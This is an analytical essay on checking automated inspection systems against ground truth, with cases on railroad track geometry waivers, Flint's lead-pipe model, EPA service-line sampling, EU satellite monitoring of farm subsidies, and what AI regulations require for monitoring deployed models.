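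The automated system found several times as many geometry defects as the inspectors did at BNSF, and about twice as many at Union Pacific. But about 98% of the defects BNSF's inspectors found were of other kinds, such as rotten ties, loose fasteners or worn switches, so neither method can replace the other.

The railroads answer that rotten ties and shifting ballast (the crushed stone under the track) eventually distort the geometry, so the system detects the symptoms. This is a fair point about slow decay, but it doesn't apply to an obstruction on the line or a crack in a rail that is still in place. AAR's *Enhancing Rail Safety Through Automated Track Inspections* (2025) concedes that people are better at checking vegetation and turnouts, where tracks divide. The FRA's 2023 report concluded that no combination of available technologies can detect every kind of defect in its rules. An amendment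 to federal law drafted by Titus (2026) would forbid waivers unless the replacement method can detect every kind, which would rule out this waiver.

### The first months

Union Pacific began implementing the ATI waiver on 29 March 2026 and BNSF on 5 April. CSX set its start for 1 July, and Norfolk Southern followed in August. BMWED's *CSX-T Moves Forward with ATI Waiver Implementation* (2026) describes the CSX plan, which covers 4,516 miles of track in 40 subdivisions, including much of the busy east coast corridor. CSX declined to collect optional data on whether the change leads to earlier repairs or fewer injuries.

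Both sides have early results that support their position. By BMWED's count, inspectors found 2,560 defects in BNSF's first month on its southern territory, and the automated system found 157. Union Pacific's *What Data Shows About Modern Track Inspections and Rail Safety* (2026) reports that the system had found more than 200 geometry defects on its waiver routes since March, five times as many as visual inspections had found.

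Union Pacific also says it inspects more often than the waiver requires, but BMWED says it has confirmation that the railroad cut its visits to one a week. If Union Pacific is right, its results are less useful than they look. The FRA warned in its decision letter that data from a railroad that hasn't reduced its visual inspections can't show that reducing them is safe.

### A score that improves when the system fails

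The waiver returns a railroad to twice-weekly inspections when its automated system finds too many defects. This works if the track deteriorates and the system stays accurate. The next table shows what happens if the system becomes less accurate instead, assuming that the railroad tests 10,000 miles a month and the system raises no false alarms.

| | Real geometry defects | Share the system finds | Defects found | Score per 100 miles | Visual inspections |
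|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good track, good system | 150 | 96% | 144 | 1.44 | Weekly |
| Bad track, good system | 300 | 96% | 288 | 2.88 | Twice a week |
| Good track, failing system | 150 | 48% | 72 | 0.72 | Weekly |
| Bad track, failing system | 300 | 48% | 144 | 1.44 | Weekly |

A failing system halves the score on good track, so the railroad appears to have improved. On bad track, the failure hides the deterioration completely. The railroad reports 1.44, as in the first row, although undetected defects have risen from 6 to 156. It keeps its permission to inspect once a week when it most needs people on the track.

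Field checks don't reveal missed defects, because crews visit only the places where the system has reported something. They would confirm 144 defects out of 144 in both the first row and the last. At CSX, inspectors couldn't confirm 33% of the defects the automated system reported. This is an estimate of the false alarm rate, and no similar figure exists for missed defects.

Even the false alarm rate is uncertain, because rails can spread under a train's weight and spring back once it has passed. An inspector with a hand gauge may then find nothing wrong at a spot that is a problem under load.

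The railroad has a reason to prefer a less sensitive system. A false alarm requires a site visit and can count towards the limit, while a missed defect has no consequence for the railroad until something goes wrong. To prevent one way of gaming the score, the FRA forbids railroads from imposing a temporary speed limit just before a test, which would loosen the standard the track has to meet, and then lifting it without making repairs. The rules contain no equivalent check for software settings that filter out too much.

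Testing more often also lowers the score, which is the number of defects per 100 miles tested. CSX tested 26,730 miles in April and found 60 geometry defects, a score of 0.22. If all of this testing was on the 4,516 miles in its plan, the system passed over each mile about six times. The same 60 defects found in a single pass would have given a score of 1.3. Frequent testing is good for safety because it finds defects sooner, but it makes scores hard to compare. It may also explain part of the fall from 3.08 to 0.24 that Gordon cited as proof that the test programmes had worked.

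The railroads also decide how to group their routes when they calculate the score. CSX put all 40 subdivisions in one group, so all 60 of its defects could have been in a single subdivision without changing its result. CSX would have needed more than 530 defects to exceed the limit. Union Pacific used ten groups, and three of its routes exceeded the multiclass limit in the first month, according to BMWED's *AAR Told Congress to Follow the Data. We Did* (2026).

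### How much the safeguards help

The strongest safeguard is that track geometry is a physical quantity. BMWED's president, Tony Cardwell, criticized the system in The Gazette's report as "a glorified tape measure," but a tape measure is much easier to check than a fraud model. The system doesn't learn from past inspections, so it can't inherit inspectors' blind spots, and nobody tries to hide a wide gauge. It can still fail if a lens gets dirty, a laser moves out of position or a software update discards valid readings.

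A railroad can detect many of these faults on defect-free track. FRA's *Automatic Track Geometry Measurement System Technology Test Programs* (2021) gives a gauge tolerance of 0.04 inches. If two vehicles measure the same mile on the same day and one consistently reads a tenth of an inch narrower, at least one of them is wrong. Each mile provides thousands of readings to compare, so this check avoids the problem that rare defects cause for random audits. CSX has three types of measuring equipment and could compare them wherever their routes overlap.

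Field checks can also reveal a constant error if the railroad compares hand measurements with the system's readings instead of just counting confirmed defects. If the hand-measured gauge suddenly becomes wider relative to those readings, the system has probably drifted. The comparison wouldn't expose a fault that deletes readings, because crews would never visit the places where readings were missing.

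The waiver requires equipment that meets the federal standard for high-speed track, and each monthly report must include a record showing whether the system worked properly during every run. These requirements should catch a broken component, but not necessarily a working one whose output the software misinterprets.

Weekly visual inspection protects against defects that geometry measurements can't show, but it is a weak test of the geometry system. CSX's inspectors covered 56,989 miles in April without finding any geometry defects, while the system found 60. Human inspectors also disagree and miss things, as the study of highway bridges showed. Still, the geometry defects they find are useful because the findings don't depend on the system. For each of the 156 that BNSF's inspectors found, the railroad could look up what the last automated run had measured at that spot. BMWED reports numerous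 cases of inspectors finding a defect after the equipment had passed, but some of those defects may have developed later, and others may have been of a kind the system can't detect.

The FRA could run this comparison itself, because the monthly reports list the type and location of each defect and who or what found it. BNSF's 2021 waiver also included a measure based on the number of defects found by visual inspection. The 2025 waiver requires railroads to report those defects but sets no limit on them. The unions nevertheless prefer the 2025 waiver's conditions overall. TTD (2026) describes its reporting rules and triggers for restoring inspections as stronger than those in BNSF's waiver.

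### The regulator's own cars

The best independent check is the FRA's fleet of measurement cars. During the test programmes, the FRA compared the railroads' findings with data from these cars and with baseline inspections by its own staff. Under the waiver, the FRA "may" run the cars on the affected routes, but it hasn't committed to doing so.

The FRA's cars surveyed 222,461 miles from January to November 2025 (FRA, 2025). The routes that Union Pacific, BNSF and CSX listed for the waiver have about 30,600 miles of track, so the fleet could measure all of it once with about a seventh of that mileage.

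A much smaller sample would expose a serious failure. If the FRA picked 1,000 miles at random from the bad track in the example and measured them on the same day as the railroad, its car should find about 30 defects. A good system would have found 29 of them, and the failing one 14. This would take less than half a percent of the fleet's mileage. For a fair comparison, the FRA would need to choose the miles itself and run its car before crews made repairs.

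Published totals cannot replace measurements of the same track at about the same time, which are the only way to tell a good railroad from a poor sensor. The FRA's cars recorded 8,452 geometry exceptions (readings outside the limits) over 188,146 miles in the first 11 months of 2024 (FRA, 2024). That is 4.5 per 100 miles, about 20 times CSX's April rate. The gap doesn't show that CSX's system misses defects, because the FRA's cars also travel over worse track and pass any given stretch less often.

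### Derailments as a substitute for checks

The FRA calls preventing derailments the most important potential benefit of the waiver, so derailment counts are a natural way to judge it. Union Pacific reports no track-caused derailments on its waiver routes as of September 2026. BMWED had earlier reported three derailments on those routes in just over a month, without giving causes. Both reports can be true, because a broken wheel or a driver's mistake can also cause a derailment.

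A short run without accidents is weak evidence of safety because accidents are rare. Suppose a railroad's routes normally have one track-caused derailment a year. The chance of having none from late March to early September is 64%. If the waiver doubled the derailment rate, the chance would still be 41%. After five months without a derailment, a manager who had initially thought the rate was equally likely to have doubled or stayed the same would still see a 39% chance that it had doubled.

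At one derailment a year, the railroad would need about ten years of records to have a good chance of detecting a doubling, and the waiver expires after five. That estimate also depends on the normal rate being known and stable, but the national number of track-caused derailments fell from 695 in 2011 to 382 in 2020, so an increase on a few routes could easily be hidden by the general decline. The same caution applies to the FRA's finding that no geometry-related derailments had occurred on the test routes by late 2021.

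Accidents are also hard to attribute to reduced inspections. Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026) describes four derailments that year on track just west of Altoona, Pennsylvania, two of them after the waiver took effect there in August. Norfolk Southern says it hadn't reduced inspections in the region and was using the automated system as a supplement, so the FRA can't use those derailments to judge the effect of fewer inspections.

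Reporting every derailment is still worthwhile, because an investigator can check what the last automated run recorded at the site and may find a fault that totals would not show. But this check comes after the damage and covers only one place.

### Digging for lead pipes in Flint

A city has to dig to find out whether a buried water pipe is made of lead, because it can't measure this from a passing vehicle. Digging is expensive, but it gives a nearly certain answer that stays true until someone replaces the pipe. Track, by contrast, can go out of shape within days of a clean inspection.

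Flint, Michigan, had to find its lead pipes after it changed its water source in 2014 and lead began to leach into the drinking water. Its records of the service lines, the pipes that connect homes to the water main, were incomplete and often wrong. Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues (2018), in *ActiveRemediation*, describe a model that used information such as a building's age and location and the old city records to estimate each home's chance of having a hazardous service line. They updated the model as crews reported their findings. They also proposed choosing some inspections for what the model would learn from them, which is the same idea as exploration in tax audits.

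Madrigal (2019), in The Atlantic's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint*, reported that the hit rate for finding pipes to replace fell after the city stopped using the model. In 2017, crews guided by the model checked 8,833 homes and replaced pipes at 6,228, a hit rate of about 70%. In 2018, a new contractor set the predictions aside. Residents wanted to know why crews had dug up a neighbour's pipe and not theirs, and under that pressure the mayor had the contractor dig across the whole city and at every house on selected blocks. By mid-December, crews had explored 10,531 properties and found 1,567 pipes to replace, a hit rate of 15%.

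Some of the fall in the hit rate would have happened anyway, because crews had already dealt with many of the likeliest homes. The 2018 digs were also useful because they tested homes that the model would have left until last. If the model had been badly wrong about those homes, the crews should have found much more lead. But the blocks weren't a random sample, so the results can't reliably estimate what the model missed. In 2019 the city agreed to use the model again as part of a legal settlement.

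Residents had a reasonable complaint even if the model was good. A family whose home has a predicted 5% chance of a lead pipe still doesn't know whether its water is safe, and waiting to see if someone gets sick is a poor way to find out. A child's blood test can detect lead exposure, but it can't identify the source, which may not be a pipe.

### Checking the pipes recorded as safe

US water utilities must keep an inventory of their service lines and replace the lead ones, generally within ten years. The danger lies in lines wrongly listed as non-lead, because nobody has a reason to dig them up. The EPA's Lead and Copper Rule Improvements, issued in October 2024, require a random check of the pipes that a utility believes to be safe.

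The rule requires utilities to draw a random sample of these lines and have someone look at each pipe in at least two places. Lines with strong evidence behind them, such as those installed after the ban on lead pipes, don't go into the pool from which the sample is drawn. The sample size depends on the size of the pool:

| Non-lead lines in the pool | Lines to check |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,500 | 20% of the pool |
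| 1,500 to 2,000 | 322 |
| More than 50,000 | 384 |

Pools of intermediate size need between 322 and 384 checks. The figure of 384 uses the same five-point margin as the sample of 385 in document searches. That margin is of little use here, since a utility hopes that hardly any of these lines contain lead. The chance of finding at least one lead line is more informative. In a pool of 50,001 lines, a sample of 384 would miss every lead line about 2% of the time if 500 were lead, and 68% of the time if 50 were. If the sample contains no lead, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 390 lead lines in the pool.

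Small utilities get less assurance. If five lines in a pool of 1,000 are wrongly listed, a 20% sample would miss all five about a third of the time. The check can reliably expose a bad set of records or a bad prediction model, but it can't guarantee that an individual household's pipe is safe.

The rule didn't require utilities to make these checks in 2026, because they don't have to comply until 1 November 2027 and the deadline for the sample is the end of 2034. The American Water Works Association, which represents utilities, challenged the rule in court, and in August 2025 the EPA said it would defend the rule. Checking once is reasonable for pipes, since a correctly identified copper pipe won't turn into lead, but it wouldn't work for a track sensor, which could pass its test and fail the following month.

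## Legal duties to check against the ground: EU farm payments and AI rules

The EPA's rule on lead pipes requires utilities to examine a random sample of the pipes they believe to be safe. EU farm law went further by requiring every member state, from 2023, to take a representative sample of subsidised fields each year and compare the payment decisions with the actual state of the land. In January 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, limited that comparison to conditions that authorities can monitor remotely.

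The Common Agricultural Policy costs about €55 billion a year, and about 6.5 million farmers claim its subsidies (Loudjani 2025, *Monitoring of Agricultural land in practice, concepts, solution, and relevance for LULUCF*, a presentation from the Commission's Joint Research Centre). Many payments depend on what a farmer does with each parcel of land, such as growing the declared crop or mowing by a set date.

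### From a sample of farms to every field

Authorities used to check about 5% of farms a year, using a few images and, on some farms, a field visit. According to a European Commission note, nearly 80% of farm checks in recent years used Earth observation (images from satellites or aircraft). Once the EU's Sentinel satellites began to supply free images about once a week, software could follow every field all year.

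At first, monitoring was optional. *Checks by monitoring*, an article in the older control rules, let authorities replace sample checks if they observed every condition that satellites could monitor. The same rules, reproduced in *Control System and Administrative Penalties in Relation to Cross Compliance*, also required checks on 1% of the farmers subject to conditions that satellites couldn't monitor. Authorities had to pick between a fifth and a quarter of that 1% at random, which gave them a very small random sample for those conditions.

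Monitoring became compulsory in 2023, although member states had until 2024 to make it fully operational. Ireland's system now covers 1.1 million declared parcels, according to Agriland's *AMS to monitor ACRES late meadow bonus payment eligibility*.

### How the system judges a field

The area monitoring system works in five steps, which the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1173* (2022) and Loudjani's slides describe:

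1. The farmer outlines each parcel on a digital map and names the crop and the payments claimed.
2. Software follows the parcel through the season. A wheat field should turn green, ripen and become bare soil after the harvest, and each event changes the signal that the satellite records.
3. The software compares these events with the conditions of the payment. It also looks for buildings, land uses that don't qualify, and changes between arable land, permanent crops and permanent grassland.
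4. It marks the parcel green (confirmed), yellow (inconclusive) or red (rejected).
5. The authority tells the farmer about any failure. The farmer can correct or withdraw the claim until a national deadline, which falls at least 15 days before the first payment.

In one example from Loudjani, the software marked 2 of 1,900 parcels red and 20 yellow. Officials follow up a yellow parcel if the result affects a payment. The other 1,878 were green, and nobody had a reason to look at them again. Farmers whose fields are wrongly marked green have no reason to object, so these errors stay hidden, like the problems in the invented agency's unflagged cases.

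### The annual assessment as first written

The EU responded to this problem with an annual quality assessment, which *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/1172* (2022) set out in detail. Each member state had to draw a representative sample of parcels and check every condition of every payment claimed on them. The sample had to cover all the area-based payments that the control system managed.

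The reference data could come from field visits or from images taken in the same calendar year. The images had to give conclusive and reliable results about conditions on the ground and, "where relevant", match the quality required for checking the national map of parcels.

The state then reported how many hectares it had made wrong decisions on, whether or not the monitoring system had made those decisions. It also reported how many parcels the system had found in breach and how many still broke the rules after the farmers' deadline for corrections. Since the sample included green parcels, the assessment could reveal breaches the system had missed. No other sensor programme covered so far was legally required to have such a check every year.

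The regulation sets no error rate at which a system fails. A member state that finds deficiencies must propose remedies, and the Commission may demand an action plan if progress is too slow. The Commission must demand one if the same serious deficiencies show no improvement in a second consecutive year. The assessment also helps estimate the error in the hectares that the state reports to the Commission, so a poor result weakens the state's performance figures.

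The design had weak points. Member states assess their own systems. They also rely mainly on the previous year's applications to choose the parcels for which the Commission buys images. The Commission may be unable to get every image for parcels added later, and a monitoring system has the least experience with newly claimed parcels.

### What changed in 2024 and 2026

The European Commission reduced the checks in two steps after farmers complained about paperwork and inspections. In early 2024 it clarified how states should carry out the assessment and use geotagged photos, which farmers take on a phone that records the place and time. It expected this to cut farm visits by up to 50%.

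The next change narrowed the definition of "monitorable". Under the 2022 rules, a condition would have counted as monitorable from 2025 if states could check it with either Sentinel data or geotagged photos. By 2027, states would have had to monitor at least 70% of the payments with conditions that they could check only with photos. The European Commission's *Reglamento de Ejecución (UE) 2024/2202 de la Comisión* (2024), the Spanish text of a September 2024 amendment, removed that duty. A condition now counts automatically only if states can check it with Sentinel data, and each state may add conditions that need photos or other data.

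This had little effect on the assessment until *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/149* (2026) tied the assessment to the narrower definition. The regulation applies from 1 January 2026.

| | Assessment under the 2022 text | Assessment since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions to check | All | Monitorable ones only |
| Payments without any monitorable condition | Included | Exempt |
| Source of reference data | Field visits or images from the same year | Images from the same year or, "when needed", field visits |
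| Errors to count | All wrong decisions on eligibility | Wrong decisions on monitorable conditions |
| Conditions for which visits may be a remedy | Those not monitored, or monitored without a clear result | Those monitored without a clear result |

Together, the two amendments give each state some control over what its own assessment covers. If a state decides not to use photos to check the mixture of plants in a cover crop, that condition isn't monitorable there and drops out of the assessment. For some payments, only some of the conditions are monitorable. A list from EUSPA, the EU's space programme agency, covers farming practices that satellites can monitor "in whole or in part". A payment with one monitorable condition and three that aren't stays in the sample, but assessors need to check only the monitorable one.

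Several kinds of field check remain:

- Assessors must still visit a sampled field "when needed". The regulation doesn't define the phrase, but the natural reading is that they must go when no image can settle whether a monitorable condition was met.
- A state may use visits as a remedy where the monitoring system gave inconclusive results.
- Each state still needs its own control system, and its inspectors may visit farms to check the conditions that satellites can't monitor. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 21.1.2026* (2026), the draft with its explanatory memorandum, relies on these national controls for all information about such conditions.
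- Separate EU rules on environmental standards require checks on at least 1% of the farmers they cover each year. Farms under 10 hectares have been exempt from these controls since 2024.

National controls could fill the gap if they included a random sample. If inspectors visit only farms that look risky, their findings are selective labels, and nobody can use them to estimate how many farms break invisible conditions. The reformed assessment can also count towards a state's duty to have a control system, though it no longer tests those conditions.

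The EU's Court of Auditors provides a statistical outside check by using a sample of payments to estimate the share of spending that breaks the rules. The Brussels Times' *Annual audit of errors in EU spending starts discharge procedure* gives the estimate for the 2024 budget as 3.6%, with an interval of 2.6% to 4.6%. The estimate is useful for judging the budget as a whole, but it would not reveal a failure in one country's monitoring of one type of meadow.

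### What makes a reference independent

The changes leave a large sample of fields with reference data, so their effect depends on which errors those data can reveal. A reference is independent of a system for a given kind of error if the cause of the system's error doesn't also affect the reference, so the same reference can be independent for one kind of error but not for another.

| Why the system wrongly passed a field | Second look at the same Sentinel images | Sharper image from another sensor | Field visit |
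|---|---|---|---|
| The software misread a clear signal | Reveals it | Reveals it | Reveals it |
| A shed is smaller than a 10-metre pixel | Misses it | Reveals it | Reveals it |
| A meadow has too few plant species | Misses it | Misses it | Reveals it in the right season |
| The farmer used a banned herbicide | Misses it | Usually misses it | May reveal it, if the visit is soon enough or includes a laboratory test |

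A person who rechecks the same Sentinel images can find processing mistakes, such as a wrong threshold or a misplaced parcel boundary, but is missing the same information the software is missing. Pekel and Kayitakire (2025) explain in *AI Super-Resolution of Satellite Imagery* that a sensor never records detail finer than its resolution, so no later processing can recover it.

Their report concerns software that sharpens satellite images with AI. Such software fills in missing detail using patterns learned from pairs of blurred and sharp images, and it can add features that don't exist or remove ones that do. In their illustration, a model turned a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama into a sharp, realistic face that belonged to no real person. A sharpened Sentinel image adds inferred detail but no new measurements, though it may look like better evidence than the original. Assessors who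 used one as a reference would sometimes be checking one model's output against another's.

The EU's requirement for conclusive images offers protection here, because assessors normally can't rely on a second look at a blurred image. The rule for photos is weaker. If a state's software judges a condition from a farmer's geotagged photo, a person is allowed to check the result by looking at the same photo. This would catch software that mistook bare soil for stubble, but not a farmer who photographed the only good corner of the field.

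Under EU rules on industrial chimneys, continuous sensors can face a stricter test. Some plants measure their mercury emissions with automatic monitors. BSI's *Stationary source emissions*, a technical standard, requires operators to calibrate these monitors against a separate reference method and test them again every year. The farm assessment still resembles this for conditions that Sentinel can see, but the new limits exclude other conditions.

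Suppose assessors sample 1,000 meadows whose farmers receive a payment with two conditions. Farmers must not mow before July, which Sentinel can check, and the meadow must contain a minimum number of plant species, which Sentinel can't check. The system catches 40 of the 50 farmers who mow early. Assume that no meadow breaks both conditions, that no other inspector has checked the species, and that field visits find every breach.

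| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Early mowing that the system missed | 10 | 10 |
| Meadows with too few species | 80 | 160 |
| Wrong decisions that an assessment of all conditions would find | 9% | 17% |
| Wrong decisions that the 2026 assessment would find | 1% | 1% |

The 2026 assessment correctly measures the monitoring system, which catches 80% of early mowing in both years. It does not reveal that wrong payments have nearly doubled. The assessment would still show if the system began to miss more early mowing, but the EU has given up much of its protection against an unnoticed rise in wrong payments.

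### The reasons for fewer visits

The European Commission describes the amendment as aligning the assessment with the scope of the monitoring system, which was never meant to count plant species. That reason is coherent but not convincing, because the assessment did more than test software. The original text counted wrong decisions from any source because the results also showed how far to trust the hectares that states reported. States still report hectares for payments whose conditions the system cannot detect.

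The main practical reason was the burden of visits on farmers and officials. A hypothetical example gives this some support. A country with 120,000 claimants and 40 kinds of area-based payment would need 10,000 field checks to cover 250 fields for each payment, the number that would let the invented agency notice a halving of recall. If every field were on a different farm, inspectors would visit 8% of claimants, more than under the old 5% sample.

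The country could have used a cheaper design, checking each payment on the ground once every four years and using images in between. That would have taken 2,500 visits a year, or about 2% of claimants, and fewer if one visit covered several payments on the same farm. A problem with a condition that images can't show might have gone unnoticed for up to four years, but that would still have been better than having no sample for that condition.

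The European Commission's *Commission delivers further CAP simplification up to €215 million for farmers* (2026) estimates that a package of nine legal acts would save farmers up to €215 million a year. Spread over 6.5 million claimants, that is up to about €33 each. The announcement doesn't give the assessment's share of those savings, so readers can't compare that share with what the dropped checks would have shown.

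The best argument for satellite monitoring is that it lets farmers correct problems early. In an Estonian example from Loudjani, software used radar two weeks before the mowing deadline to find grassland that farmers had not yet mown, and the authority sent those farmers a reminder. A farmer who mows in time keeps the payment and the public gets the mown field it paid for, whereas a visit in September would have led only to a penalty.

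However, this benefit comes from monitoring every field, and it would remain the same if assessors also checked a few conditions the satellite cannot see. Early warnings teach farmers which conditions the satellite can check. Most will make fewer mistakes, but a dishonest farmer can learn which conditions never lead to a message. Nobody has measured how often this happens, and doing so would require ground checks.

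Some evidence supported the objections to photos. The European Commission's *The Commission continues to simplify the common agricultural policy for EU farmers* (2024) describes a survey in which half of the respondents who applied for support didn't send photos from mobile devices. About half of those who did had trouble because it took too long, was difficult or gave them no feedback on whether a picture was good enough. These problems are reasons to improve the app or send an inspector instead, but not to leave the condition unchecked.

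The consultation on the 2026 amendment drew only six responses, from two farmers' associations, one non-governmental organisation and three citizens. Most welcomed the change. National experts had also discussed the draft. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) records that, in the wider debate a year earlier, 60 non-governmental organisations had stressed that performance reporting was needed for accountability and accurate monitoring of the funds.

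Five days after adopting the amendment, the Commission published a report on how the policy was working. According to Agence Europe's *Positive report from European Commission on delivery model for 2023-2027 CAP*, the report describes satellite monitoring as a way to verify eligibility without on-the-spot controls. Satellites can verify a mowing date this way, but not compliance with a herbicide ban.

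### What general AI rules require

EU farm law specifies a sample to check and a reference to check it against. Most public inspection models have no such law, so an agency's duties depend on general AI rules. The question for each rule is whether it requires someone to examine cases the system passed, or only requires the agency to monitor the system.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its main duties to systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim those benefits. It is doubtful whether a farm subsidy counts as an essential benefit. Models that rank restaurants or schools for inspection aren't on the high-risk list, and tax authorities' administrative systems generally fall outside the act's law enforcement category.

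Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The provider, the organisation that develops the system, must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, and Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to monitor its operation. An agency that builds its own system has both sets of duties.

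None of these articles explicitly requires fresh labels. A provider could satisfy the wording of Article 72 with hit rates, complaints and records of errors that users noticed. A regulator could reasonably take the stricter view that showing consistent accuracy requires periodic tests against ground truth, but the text does not settle the question.

Article 15 also requires developers of systems that continue to learn after launch to eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to take measures against any feedback loops that remain. This could cover a fraud model that updates itself every night. It is less clear whether it covers one like Rotterdam's, which the city retrained once a year, because the city could treat each version as a new system. The clause doesn't cover a model that doesn't learn after launch, even if its managers judge it by the cases it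 chose.

Most of the act's high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as benefit decisions. Under either date, the act gives providers and public authorities until 2 August 2030 to make high-risk systems already in use comply, unless a significant design change makes the duties apply sooner.

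In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget, which sets management rules for federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, and monitor them afterwards for changes in the system, its data or its context. They must also carry out periodic human review where feasible. Agencies had a year to document these practices, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive them in some circumstances.

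Human review does not necessarily provide ground truth. Staff could review the software's logs, or reread files the model flagged, without examining any case it had passed. An agency could also argue that a model that only ranks cases isn't high-impact, because an auditor makes the decision. Agencies also need staff to carry out the rules, and the IRS team responsible for AI governance lost most of its people in 2025.

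GAO's 2021 accountability framework for AI comes closest to describing the problem. It recommends that agencies plan continuous or routine monitoring, set acceptable ranges for data drift and model drift, document the results, and check that the system is still useful. An agency can measure data drift, a change in the inputs, without labels, but it needs labels to properly measure model drift, a change in how well the model performs. The framework is a nonbinding guide for managers and auditors, and it leaves the method of measurement to agencies.

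| Rule | Binding? | Must somebody check cases that the system passed? |
|---|---|---|
| EU farm assessment, 2022 text | Yes | Yes, for all conditions, in a representative sample every year |
| EU farm assessment, since 2026 | Yes | Yes, but only for monitorable conditions and mainly with images |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for high-risk systems | Not expressly |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Yes, for federal agencies' high-impact AI | Not expressly |
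| GAO framework | No | Not expressly, though a limit on model drift is hard to apply otherwise |

The benefits office from the discussion of concept shift could follow all three general rules and still collect no labels on unflagged cases. Its model flags the 1,000 claims in 10,000 that list a second address. Before launch, the office tests the model on old claims and declares that it is right 93% of the time. Afterwards, it logs every score, reports a steady hit rate of 40%, compares each month's forms with the old ones, and accepts a population stability index of up to 0.1. Each quarter, staff reread some of the flagged files and record that they agree with the model.

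Then the 500 extra problem claims arrive, all with a single address, and recall halves as before. The office's auditors would still find a monitoring plan, a drift limit that nothing has breached and a complete set of records. A rule like the 2022 farm assessment would also have required the office to check a representative sample of the 9,000 claims that the model passed. In a sample of 250, inspectors would have expected to find about 3 problems before the change and 17 after it.
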